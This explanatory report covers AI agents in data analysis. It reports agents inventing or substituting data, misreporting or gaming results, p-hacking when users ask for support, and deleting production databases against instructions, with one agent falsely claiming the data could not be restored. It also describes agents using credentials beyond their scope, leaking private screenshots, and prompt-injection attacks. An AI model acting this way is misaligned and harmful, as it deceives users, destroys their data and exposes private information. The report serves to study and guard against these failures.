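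Miao and colleagues acknowledge that more than one test can suit the same question, so some of these misses may be defensible choices. The conclusion scores are therefore better evidence of real errors than the *p*-value scores. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

Miao and colleagues also trained a small model on artificial statistics problems and compared one run per task before and after training. Tasks that met the strict standard rose from 124 to 212. Operational failures, in which the agent did not complete the task properly, fell from 185 to 36, while all other failures rose from 116 to 177. The trained model was clearly better, but a user could mistake a larger share of its failures for a finished analysis. Among these remaining failures, the researchers found no case in which the agent analysed the right data with the right statistical model but got the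 *p*-value wrong. Most came from mis-specifying the statistical model or mishandling problems in the data.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when analysts build or test a predictive model using information that would not be available when the model is used in practice. It makes the model look better than it is.

Suppose a company wants to predict which customers will cancel. It has records of 1,000 past customers, 100 of whom cancelled. One column holds the date of the final invoice, which the billing system fills in after a cancellation. The column contains a date for 95 of the customers who cancelled and for none of those who stayed. An agent looking for useful columns will find that this one predicts cancellation almost perfectly. A model that uses it alone correctly classifies 995 of the 1,000 customers, or 99.5%.

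The company then runs the model on its current customers. None of them has a final invoice yet, so the model predicts that nobody will cancel. If 10% do, the model is right 90% of the time, but it misses every customer the company wanted to find. Testing the model on held-back past customers would not have revealed the problem, because their records contain the same column.

Leakage can also come from the way an analyst divides the data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes models trained and tested on different records from the same patient. Such a model can do well on the test by recognising the patient, and will do worse on patients who weren't in the training data. The guide suggests treating implausibly high accuracy from one or two columns as a warning sign.

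Agents make these mistakes in practice. *AdaPRA* (2026), in which one agent reviews another's solutions, gives two examples. One solution split a series of seismic recordings at random between training and test data, so the model could learn from moments after the ones it had to predict. Another predicted a physical quantity for molecules from components of that same quantity. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), an agent added 80 training examples and reported that accuracy had risen by 3.33 percentage points. It did not mention that eight of the added examples were slightly altered copies of records from the set it used to measure accuracy.

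An October 2026 study examined agents' solutions to 220 data science tasks. Most of the solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation, even with stronger models and more complex harnesses, according to SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026). Solutions with leakage tended to report higher accuracy. SnipVote publishes AI-written summaries and warns that they may contain errors. This one does not give the exact share of solutions with failures or the number of serious failures.

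A link between leakage and higher accuracy is to be expected when an agent tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score, because a version that leaks will probably score highest. *LeakBench* (2026) found this pattern in tests with hospital data, where the agents with the highest apparent scores were the ones that failed an audit for leakage. A model that makes predictions at admission can use only what the hospital knows by then, but agents chose length of stay and later laboratory results. One small language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, built a predictor that appeared to score 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1 and scored 0.14 without the leaking variables. A separate model that an expert designed to use only admission data scored 0.12, so a comparison of apparent scores would have ranked it well below the leaking predictor.

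Pressure from the user makes the problem worse. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment with 13 agents and 34 tasks in which a user kept asking for a higher score on a public test file that included the answers. In 403 runs, an agent raised the score with a shortcut that did not improve results on a hidden test, usually copying the public answers or training on them. Stronger models did this more often. Explicitly telling agents not to use the public answers mostly stopped it, which suggests that many agents could follow the rule but did not assume it.

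People have made the same mistakes for years. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* counts about 650 scientific papers affected by leakage and suggests that the real number is far higher, because systematic searches for leakage often find it in most of the studies sampled. A high rate of such mistakes among agents therefore does not prove that they are worse than researchers. But an agent can build many more models in a day than a person can, without anyone looking closely at any of them.

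*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), an earlier study, had a more reassuring result on one form of leakage, the use of test labels in training. It tested two open-source "AI scientist" systems, which go from an idea to a written paper without human help. The researchers invented a puzzle in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes, so that no model could have seen the answers online. They then reversed the correct label on 20% or 30% of the test examples. With 20% reversed, a system that had learned the rule perfectly would match only 80% of the labels, so a clearly higher score would suggest that it had trained on them. Neither system produced such a score.

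Both systems used test results to decide which experiments to write up, favouring those with strong test scores even if the training or validation results were weak. This selective reporting inflates the published score much as leakage does.

### Invented and substituted data

Besides analysing real data wrongly, an agent can analyse data it made up. Suppose it cannot open the file of March sales. It generates 1,000 sample sales to get its code working, as programmers often do before the real data arrive. The code runs, and the agent writes its report on March sales from the sample. Every calculation is correct, so checking the arithmetic will not reveal the problem. A reader has to trace the numbers back to the file they came from.

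Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah found that both AI scientist systems they studied occasionally created their own synthetic datasets, or used only part of the data they were given, without mentioning it in the resulting papers. Shah later put it more strongly at a research integrity conference, saying that the systems fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected, according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop one of the systems, called the findings "worth taking seriously" and pointed out that such tools already carry warnings that they need human oversight.

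These problems are hard to detect from the finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah used a language model to judge whether projects were flawed. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

Agents may also change part of the method. *Beyond Execution* (2026), by Lezhi Yu and colleagues, describes research agents that quietly shrink a dataset, shorten the training or replace a failed component with a table of ready-made answers. Because the code still runs, the work will pass a test that checks nothing else.

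Measured rates vary greatly with the kind of problem. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) analyses 540 verdicts on papers that AI agents wrote. The papers failed only 1% of the checks for hard-coded values, meaning results that the agent typed into the code instead of calculating them. They failed 52% of the checks of whether the paper matched the code, and 38% of the checks of whether the paper's numbers could be traced to their source. GPT-6 Astra never failed the comparison of paper and code, Claude Opus 5.5 failed it 28% of the time, and six other agents failed it 56% to 84% of the time.

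The 1% figure is encouraging, but it covers only hard-coded results. An agent could pass this check with a script that generates sample sales and averages them, and still report on data that do not exist. The figure also comes from research projects, so it is little guide to what an agent would do when it is denied access to a company database.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) found no cheating in a sample of 40 runs by agents improving scientific models. Auditing agents based on three companies' models each reviewed all 40 runs, and the same auditors had caught all five known cases of cheating from a pilot study. But they were looking for attempts to game the evaluation and would not have counted an honest mistake in the analysis.

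Some automated checks cannot detect made-up results because they test only whether documents agree. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested this by planting false results in scientific projects. In 25 cases, the researchers wrote the same wrong number into the log, the results file and the report, so everything agreed except the code. A check of the links between these files missed the false numbers. A language model that worked out the results again from the code and inputs flagged 23 of the 25, in one case finding a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. It also flagged 12 of 74 projects that the researchers had believed to be correct. After reading those 12 reports, they concluded that the model was right about eight.

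## How the choice of method changes the finding

Rerunning an agent's code can expose numbers the agent made up or miscalculated, but it won't reveal that the agent picked the analysis with the most striking result from many reasonable ones, because every calculation in that analysis may be correct.

Suppose a manager asks an AI agent whether a discount made customers more likely to order again. The agent has to decide whether to include wholesale customers, whether "again" means within 30, 60 or 90 days, whether to leave out people who joined during the sale, and whether to adjust for region. These choices alone allow 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 analyses. A specification is one complete set of choices about the variables, the sample, the statistical model and the test. Analytic flexibility means that one question has several defensible specifications, which may give different answers.

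P-hacking means choosing among specifications by whether the result is statistically significant, usually with a *p*-value below 0.05. If 22 of the 24 analyses show no effect and the report presents only one of the other two, a reviewer may find no fault with that analysis, but the report is misleading because it omits the other 23. An analyst can p-hack without being dishonest, and even with a single test, by seeing on a chart that the gap is widest at 60 days and testing only that period.

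### How repeated testing produces false positives

When there is no real effect, a valid test at the 5% level still gives a significant result 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Tests on the same data are rarely independent. Two specifications that differ only in whether they adjust for region use the same customers and will usually agree. If every pair of the 20 results has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive falls to about 42%. At a correlation of 0.9 it is about 15%, and if all 20 tests are identical, it is 5%. These figures are for two-sided tests with normally distributed results. Trying 20 versions of one comparison is therefore less likely to produce a false positive than testing 20 unrelated outcomes.

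But agents can run far more than 20 tests. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) looked at reports in which agents had tried to correct for repeated testing. For three current models, the median number of tests the agents counted was between 312 and 378.

### How much agents' answers vary

Human analysts also disagree. In one study, 29 teams used the same data to examine whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Studies like this take months or years to organise, but agents can repeat an analysis thousands of times.

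In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents analyse the football data and two other datasets. One came from a randomised trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down. The other came from American election surveys, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more TV news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. The researchers told every agent which quantity to estimate and left the other choices open. The agents ran on two Claude and two Qwen models from 2025. One of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also audited all 4,946 runs, including its own, and rejected a third of them for problems such as invented results.

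In the remaining runs, estimates of the effect of TV news still varied widely, from negative to positive, depending on choices such as how many other variables the agent adjusted for and how it combined election years.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) compared newer agents with human teams on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three human teams had already tested this on the same international survey data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on that data, 20 times each. Claude Code estimated an average of 53 statistical models per run. Codex averaged 18, close to the average for a random sample of 20 human teams.

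Most estimates were not significantly different from zero (77% for Claude Code, 61% for Codex and 59% for the sampled teams). Two Claude Code runs and three Codex runs concluded that immigration reduces support, a similar share to the 8 in 72 among human teams. The agents did not reach these results by copying the humans' methods, since no agent's specification exactly matched any of the sampled teams' across 174 recorded choices.

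A comparison with economists is also fairly favourable to agents. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Serafin Grundl, who compared agents and economists on the same causal questions. Their median estimates were generally similar. The agents' estimates varied substantially from run to run, but the economists produced more extreme estimates. AI reviewers ranked all three agents above the economists, whichever model did the reviewing. This ranking is weaker evidence than the estimates because AI reviewers may favour work that resembles their own.

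The similar medians suggest that agents do not tend to produce higher or lower estimates than economists overall. But someone who runs an agent once gets a single estimate, which may differ from the median.

### Whether an agent with no stake will p-hack

One might expect agents to p-hack less than people do. The argument is that researchers p-hack because significant results bring them publications, jobs and funding. An agent gains none of these, so it would choose a method on its merits, and handing it the analysis should remove the main cause of selective reporting.

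An agent has no career to advance, but selection doesn't require a personal motive. People also select by accident, as with the chart of repeat orders. Bias can also come from the user's stake in the result, which an agent may act on because it follows instructions. Another source is the agent's training, which leaves it with expectations about which findings are plausible. Experiments have tested the effect of giving agents a belief, asking them for a particular result, and leaving them to their own expectations.

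Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions: immigration and support for welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. The prompt stated the belief in a short paragraph and told the agent to analyse the data rigorously, but the agent was otherwise free to reach any conclusion. Each agent ran Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, tried 100 specifications over ten rounds and reported one. The 20 agents assigned to each belief produced 160 reports in total.

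On all four questions, the findings leaned towards the assigned beliefs. On immigration, the two camps' estimates differed by 72% as much as those of human researchers with opposing views. Shuffling the data to remove any real relationship reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

The camps' results were almost the same in the first round but diverged as the agents explored. For example, agents from both camps got a negative estimate from a simple regression. An anti-immigration agent read this as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while a pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimate and adjusted for them. The gap widened further when the agents chose which results to report.

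Reviewing the analyses would not have prevented this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them, and the pass rate did not differ significantly between the camps. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40 analyses, and most of the experts passed 31 of the 40.

Newer models seem to resist this kind of steering. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the immigration experiment with the same prompts. With Sonnet 4.6, they got much the same result as before. Thirteen of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, no agent reported a significant effect that matched its assigned belief.

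### What happens when the user asks for support

A direct request for a supportive result has a stronger effect on an agent's conclusion than a stated belief. Alizadeh and colleagues tested both on the immigration question. One prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Another told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to that hypothesis. The table shows how many of the 20 runs in each group concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

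| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| States a belief in the hypothesis | 5 | 4 |
| Asks for results that fit the hypothesis | 18 | 5 |

When the prompt asked for support, Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its conclusions. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 19% under the neutral prompt to 26%, a difference small enough to be chance. The way the agent drew conclusions from its estimates changed more. Under the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions cited a rule from its plan, such as requiring significant negative estimates for at least four of six outcomes. Only 2 of 20 did when the prompt asked for support.

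Bertran and colleagues also found that what the prompt asked agents to do affected their conclusions more than what the agents expected to find. Agents that expected the hypothesis to be true reached only slightly more favourable conclusions than agents that expected it to be false. Agents asked to search exhaustively for support were 34 to 66 percentage points more likely to report it than the sceptical agents. The strongest version of this prompt also told the agent to hide the instruction from the reader. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs that searched for support, compared with just over a fifth of the others, but excluding the rejected runs did not eliminate the difference.

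Miao and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier work, including *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a working paper by Asher and colleagues. In that work, explicit prompting could get agents to inflate their estimates, while ordinary wording or a hint at the desired direction changed results only modestly.

An innocent-sounding request can lead agents to report many false findings. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured after 6 and 12 months. They asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" and let them explore the data. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the trials, Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 88% and GPT-6 Luna in 98%. If the 18 measurements were independent, testing each one once would give at least one significant result about 60% of the time. GPT-6 Luna's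 rate is therefore hard to explain unless it searched more widely, for example through subgroups of participants.

### Selection that nobody asked for

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) changed the labels on identical data, without giving agents a belief or requesting a particular result. In the medical task, agents analysed 20,000 artificial patient records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The task called the exposure alcohol in some runs, COVID-19 vaccination in others and "exposure X" in the rest.

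The exposure was harmful in this dataset. An agent could find the effect by adjusting for patients' characteristics from before the exposure. Also adjusting for later clinic visits and medication, which the exposure could affect, shrank the estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 chose this mistaken adjustment for its final answer in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccine runs.

Some caution about the vaccine would be reasonable, since less plausible claims need stronger evidence. To separate caution from choosing a method for its result, Yang built a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless and the same mistaken adjustment made it look harmful. If the agents had adjusted for later visits because they thought those visits were more relevant to vaccines, they should again have done so more often in the vaccine runs. Instead, GLM-5.2 made the adjustment in 20% of the alcohol runs and Gemini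 3.5 Flash in 12%, and neither made it in any vaccine run. In the first dataset, both had made it more often in the vaccine runs, so they tended to make the mistake when it moved the result towards what they already believed.

The evidence is weaker for the other two agents. Claude Opus 4.8 never chose the adjustment in the second dataset, and GPT-5.6 Sol never chose it in either. Yang calls the evidence of motivated reasoning suggestive. The evidence for the simpler claim that labels affect conclusions is stronger, because most agents' answers also leaned towards their prior beliefs in tasks about election fraud and military forecasts.

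Agents do not always choose analyses by their significance, even when the prompt pushes them to. Gunsilius and colleagues gave several models the data from a famous study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not. The prompt asked for the most statistically compelling finding. GPT-6 Luna tended to choose analyses that came out significant. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not, and explained that picking the smallest of about 30 *p*-values would overstate the evidence. It sometimes recognised the study, but it behaved much the same when the researchers disguised the data. However, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is the same model that reported a significant result in 74% of the trials with no effect.

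The evidence supports the claim that recent agents often ignore a political belief in the prompt, but it also shows that an agent with no stake in the result can still p-hack. In another test, a pro-immigration think tank asked GPT-6 Luna for its "most compelling finding." The client's politics did not affect which result the model chose, but the request for something compelling did. The model compared six outcomes and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate, which was that immigration was associated with lower support for welfare.

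### Running many specifications and reporting them all

One remedy is to report the whole range of results instead of one. The analyst lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs every sensible combination, and plots the estimates in order of size, with the choices behind each one shown underneath. Researchers call the plot a specification curve and the approach multiverse analysis. In the discount example, the manager would see all 24 estimates and would know to ask why if the effect appeared only in the analyses that used a 60-day period.

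Producing many specifications used to take a lot of work, but Miao and colleagues report that an agent could produce about 100 in 15 minutes for $1.68. Using agents with positive, negative and neutral views of immigration, they collected 4,392 specifications that passed an AI review. About 71% of the estimates were negative. The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Using the number of immigrants already living in a country favoured negative results, while using new arrivals favoured positive ones.

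They also propose an *m*-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the alternative specifications. It is twice the share of specifications whose estimates are at least as extreme in the same direction. If 2% of the specifications give an estimate at least as negative as the reported one, the *m*-value is 4%. Of the human teams' analyses, 13.5% had an *m*-value below 5%, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the same set of specifications.

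The *m*-value depends on what is in the collection. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views could make an extreme negative result look ordinary. A typical result can also be wrong if most specifications share a flaw. The 71% is not the probability that immigration reduces support, because an agent could have produced a different percentage by trying more variations of one measure.

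Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and the range of results. In their experiment and that of Alizadeh and colleagues, readers would have seen from the prompt that the agent was looking for support, which might not have been clear from the report.

### Fixing the plan beforehand

Preregistration prevents selection by settling most choices before anyone sees the results. The researcher writes down the hypothesis, sample, variables, statistical model and test, then files the plan with a public registry that records the date. After running the planned analysis, the researcher reports the result whether or not it is significant and labels any other analysis as exploratory. A company can do much the same with a dated document that a colleague keeps.

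When an agent does the work, the plan also needs a rule for drawing a conclusion from the estimates, because Claude Code's conclusions on immigration changed far more than its estimates. The person should write the plan before giving the agent the data. In the minimum-wage experiment, 98% of GPT-6 Luna's runs had already tried an analysis before the agent wrote its first script, so a plan the agent wrote at that point would have come too late.

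A detailed plan can narrow the range of answers considerably. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate.

Partial instructions help less. With Yang's original instructions, GLM-5.2 correctly identified the vaccine as harmful in 12% of runs. This rose to 28% when the instructions specified the total effect of the exposure, and to 46% when they also specified that the visits and medication came after the exposure. When the exposure was called alcohol, GLM-5.2 was right every time. Someone also has to check that the agent followed the plan, since some agents in the eye study included a variable that the researchers had told them to leave out.

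A fixed plan prevents useful discoveries as well as false ones. For example, it would miss that the discount worked only for new customers if nobody had thought to test them separately. One compromise is to split the data at random. The agent explores one half freely and proposes a single specification, which someone then tests once on the other half. Each half contains fewer customers than the full dataset, so this approach is more likely to miss a small effect.

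### Preregistering for a model not yet released

Ordinary preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet. If a language model labels the data, a researcher can relabel them at any time, changing the prompt until the result is significant, which is a form of the LLM hacking described earlier. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes committing to label the data with a model that nobody can use yet.

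The researcher first develops the method on current models, then preregisters the data, prompt, settings and statistical test, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, and might name certain model families and a maximum price. When the first eligible model comes out, the researcher runs the analysis on it and reports the result. A prompt that worked because of an older model's quirks will often fail on the new one.

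Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they knew the true answer. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. Presumably none were, because the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, models judged on which of two consecutive days a person ate fewer calories. The second day should have been lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 74% of cases for the reviews and 73% for the diets.

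The result for the reviews is more convincing than the result for the diet task. In the diet task, a false effect meant that the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 comparisons. A model that guessed at random would do this about 31% of the time, so a false effect produced by guessing would fail to reappear on the next model about 69% of the time, which is close to the reported 73%. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own study. Of seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, six did not produce one on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards.

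The method prevents researchers from tailoring a prompt to a model, but they can still choose a convenient regression. If a company already has its sales figures and an agent has found a favourable specification, a new model that runs the same code will get the same answer.

### Correcting a p-value for the agent's own selection

Agents sometimes try to correct for their own searches by raising the *p*-value according to the number of tests they ran. In the minimum-wage experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol counted 26 specifications and raised its *p*-value from 0.027 to 0.70. But when Gunsilius and colleagues ran the model again on random parts of the data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. Such a correction is valid only if the list of tests is fixed before the agent sees the data and includes everything the agent might have reported. The agents' lists contained only the tests they had tried. In the simulated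 trials with no effect, the agents never used the corrected *p*-value as their headline result.

Gunsilius and colleagues instead measure how much the agent's choice depends on the result. This is possible because an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of what it found. Their method has five steps:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports one analysis with its *p*-value.
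2. A program draws many smaller random samples from the data and runs the agent's original code on each.
3. The program puts samples with a *p*-value at or below the reported one in a favourable group and the rest in an unfavourable group.
4. A fresh copy of the agent receives each sample with the original prompt and chooses its own analysis.
5. The researcher counts how often the new runs choose the original analysis in each group and uses the two rates to correct the *p*-value.

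If *p* is the reported *p*-value, *a*₁ the rate in the favourable group and *a*₀ the rate in the unfavourable group, the correction is:

corrected *p* = *p* × *a*₁ / (*p* × *a*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *a*₀)

When there is no real effect, a valid test gives a *p*-value of *p* or less in a share *p* of datasets. The formula calculates that share only among the datasets where the agent would have chosen this analysis. If the agent chooses it equally often in datasets with a *p*-value of *p* or less and in the remaining datasets, the *p*-value stays the same.

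In the think-tank example, GPT-6 Luna reported a *p*-value of 0.0123. In new runs, the agent chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable samples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%). The corrected value is 0.0123 × 0.158 / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064), or about 0.03. The agent's choice depended on the result, but the finding remained significant after the correction.

The correction worked well when there was no real effect to find. In the simulated trials, it reduced GPT-6 Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. The researchers also altered data from three published studies so that the treatment had no effect, and on these data the correction reduced the rate from 97% to 5.9%.

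The corrected test also missed some real effects. When the simulated programme did raise employment, a test chosen in advance detected a smaller effect 79% of the time and the corrected test 50% of the time. For a larger effect, the figures were 99% and 88%. A researcher who knows the question beforehand is therefore better off preregistering the test, and the correction is more useful for open-ended exploration. The correction also requires many additional runs of the agent, about 240 for each dataset from the published studies.

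The method requires a *p*-value that would be valid if the analysis had been chosen in advance, and data made up of independent units, such as separate people or whole countries. It therefore doesn't work on a single series of monthly sales. The agent must also choose among analyses in much the same way on small samples as on the full data, and choose the original analysis often enough to measure. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, no new run chose the original analysis, so the researchers could not estimate a correction.

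Gunsilius and colleagues also assume that the agent's code does what the agent reports and that the agent correctly judges whether two analyses are the same. They call this assumption "trust your agent". Agents' papers often fail to match their code, so someone should check both parts of the assumption before relying on the corrected value. The correction would not fix a duplicated order or a wrong filter, because the same faulty code would run on every sample.

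Finally, the user must write the prompt without looking at the data and leave it unchanged. If a manager reads the first answer, asks the agent to try again without the wholesale customers and keeps the version they prefer, the manager has also made a selection. The method cannot repeat that selection when it reruns the agent on new samples.

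## What an agent may read, change and send

An agent can analyse data correctly and still publish someone's salary or delete the source table. The harm it can do depends on its access rights.

Read access lets an agent see data, such as a table of orders or a folder of contracts. Write access lets it change or delete data, and sometimes the servers that hold it. Outbound access lets it send information elsewhere, for example by emailing a report or posting to a web page. One credential can grant all three, so a team that connects an agent to a database to answer questions may also have given it permission to delete everything in it.

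### A correct average that reveals a salary

Suppose an analyst who may see everyone's pay asks an agent to write a monthly summary of a team and publish it on the company's internal site. The agent inherits the analyst's permissions, as OpenAI's in-house agent does, so it can read the salary table. It reports that the team has 11 members with an average salary of $59,000. Last month's summary gave 10 members and an average of $58,000. If one person joined and nobody else's pay changed, any colleague can work out what the new member earns:

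11 × $59,000 − 10 × $58,000 = $649,000 − $580,000 = $69,000

Both averages are correct, and the analyst had the right to run both queries. The system checked whether the analyst was allowed to see salaries, but nothing checked whether the readers were. A rule against publishing averages for fewer than ten people would have allowed both figures. Rounding both averages to the nearest thousand would help more, because the new salary could then be anywhere from about $58,500 to $79,500.

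A stricter solution is to have the agent write the summary under an account with only the readers' access rights. The agent then cannot open the salary table, whatever the analyst asks for. This also keeps harmless figures, such as the company's total payroll, out of the summary unless someone responsible for the salary data releases them separately.

Shared memory can cause the same problem. Users of the agent that Xu and colleagues built can save company-wide corrections. If a correction mentions a figure from a restricted table, the figure could reach people who can't open that table.

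### Instructions hidden in data

When an agent opens a document, the harness adds the contents to the same prompt as the user's question, and the model processes it all as one stream of text. If a customer complaint or a spreadsheet cell contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow it as if the user had written it. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent this by passing the command and the data to the database separately. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this remedy does not work for language models, because a model has no internal boundary between instructions and data and only predicts the next token. Developers can label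 outside text as data or train models to give it less weight, which makes an attack harder but may never rule it out. David C therefore advises limiting what a model can do if an attack succeeds, and not using one at all where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent that reads customers' messages, queries the sales database and emails its findings has all three. An outsider could plant instructions in a message that make the agent send private data to the outsider. Removing any one of the three largely prevents this theft. Outbound access is often the easiest to remove, since the agent can usually show its report to the user and let the user send it. Planted instructions may still distort the analysis.

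Removing it does not protect the data from damage, because a planted instruction could still make an agent with write access delete a table. David C recommends a broader rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company could apply this to complaints by having a model with no tools read them and return only a category from a fixed list. A second model, which never sees the complaints, could then query the database and count the categories. A malicious complaint might still get the wrong label, but it could not direct a query. The second model would also be unable to follow up an unusual complaint, which is part of what makes agents useful.

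### Three deleted databases

Agents have also done serious damage when no attacker was involved. The best-documented cases come from software development, where agents often have more write access than an analyst would need but use much the same kinds of databases and credentials.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. SaaStr recounts that the agent had direct access to the live data because Replit used a single database for development and production (the version that real users rely on). After some queries came back empty, the agent deleted records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies, although Lemkin had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then falsely told him that he could not restore the data. He recovered it himself, according to Fortune (2025). heise online's *Artificial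 intelligence* adds that the app was only a demonstration, although the deleted data was real.

Replit responded by separating development and production databases, improving its restore function and announcing a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now says in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and generally reads it through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect live data indirectly. If it changes the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, Replit makes the same change to the production database when the user publishes a new version. Replit first flags any changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

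The engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a much larger database in February 2026. He describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata. He had let Claude Code run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a file listing what it manages. Because he had left this file on his old computer, Terraform treated his existing systems as missing and began to build duplicates. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

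While the agent was working, Grigorev copied the old file across, and the agent loaded it. The agent then proposed using Terraform's "destroy" command as a simpler way to clean up. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he did not stop it. But the file listed the real systems, and the command deleted a course website, its database with two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the site, found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours later.

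Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the set-up mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev also blames his own reliance on the agent. It had earlier advised him to keep his new project separate from the course website, but he refused, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He also keeps backups that Terraform does not control, and a program restores one every night to check that it works.

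In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's production database while trying to fix a login problem. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the data. The agent found an access token on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the PocketOS account, and the agent used it to send Railway a delete command. A deletion made through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but a command sent directly by a program took effect at once.

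The backups also disappeared from view. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said staff were reconstructing data from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later restored the database and extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions, including those of backups. It also promised to make the scope of each token clearer.

Crane published the agent's explanation, in which it said it had guessed. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database*, cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation. A model asked why it did something generates a plausible answer, which may not describe what led to the action, so the record of commands is better evidence. Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, and Lemkin had given his agent written warnings, but both agents still had the credentials to take the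 actions these instructions prohibited.

### Data that reached the wrong people

Once someone has read a confidential document, the disclosure can't be undone, whereas a backup can restore a deleted file. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* describes a leak reported by the security firm Glow. Programmers often attach screenshots to proposed code changes so that colleagues can see the effect. The command-line tool that the agents used could not attach images to private projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so agents put the screenshots in public projects and linked to them. Some images showed financial data or client information.

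These agents had private data and outbound access, and they made the images public because that was the easiest way to finish the task, not because an outsider had tricked them. Some agents saved the workaround as a reusable instruction and repeated it for every piece of work. In 93% of cases the images were in projects under the developer's own username, where the employer was less likely to notice them.

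In January 2025, a customer of the software company Sage asked its accounting assistant, Copilot, for recent invoices and received data from other customers' accounts, according to a source cited in Landymore's *Accounting Firm’s AI Caught Telling Customers About Each Others’ Financial Records*. Sage took the assistant offline for several hours and fixed the fault. The company disputed part of the source's account, saying that a very small number of customers had seen unrelated business information and that no invoices were exposed.

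### What the usual safeguards miss

An agent that inherits an employee's permissions can open only the files that the employee can open. But many employees can open more files than their employer realises, because of old sharing links and overly broad groups. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* reports a warning from Michael Bargury, whose company sells AI security. He argues that companies have relied on such files being tedious to find, and that an agent can search for them without the tedium.

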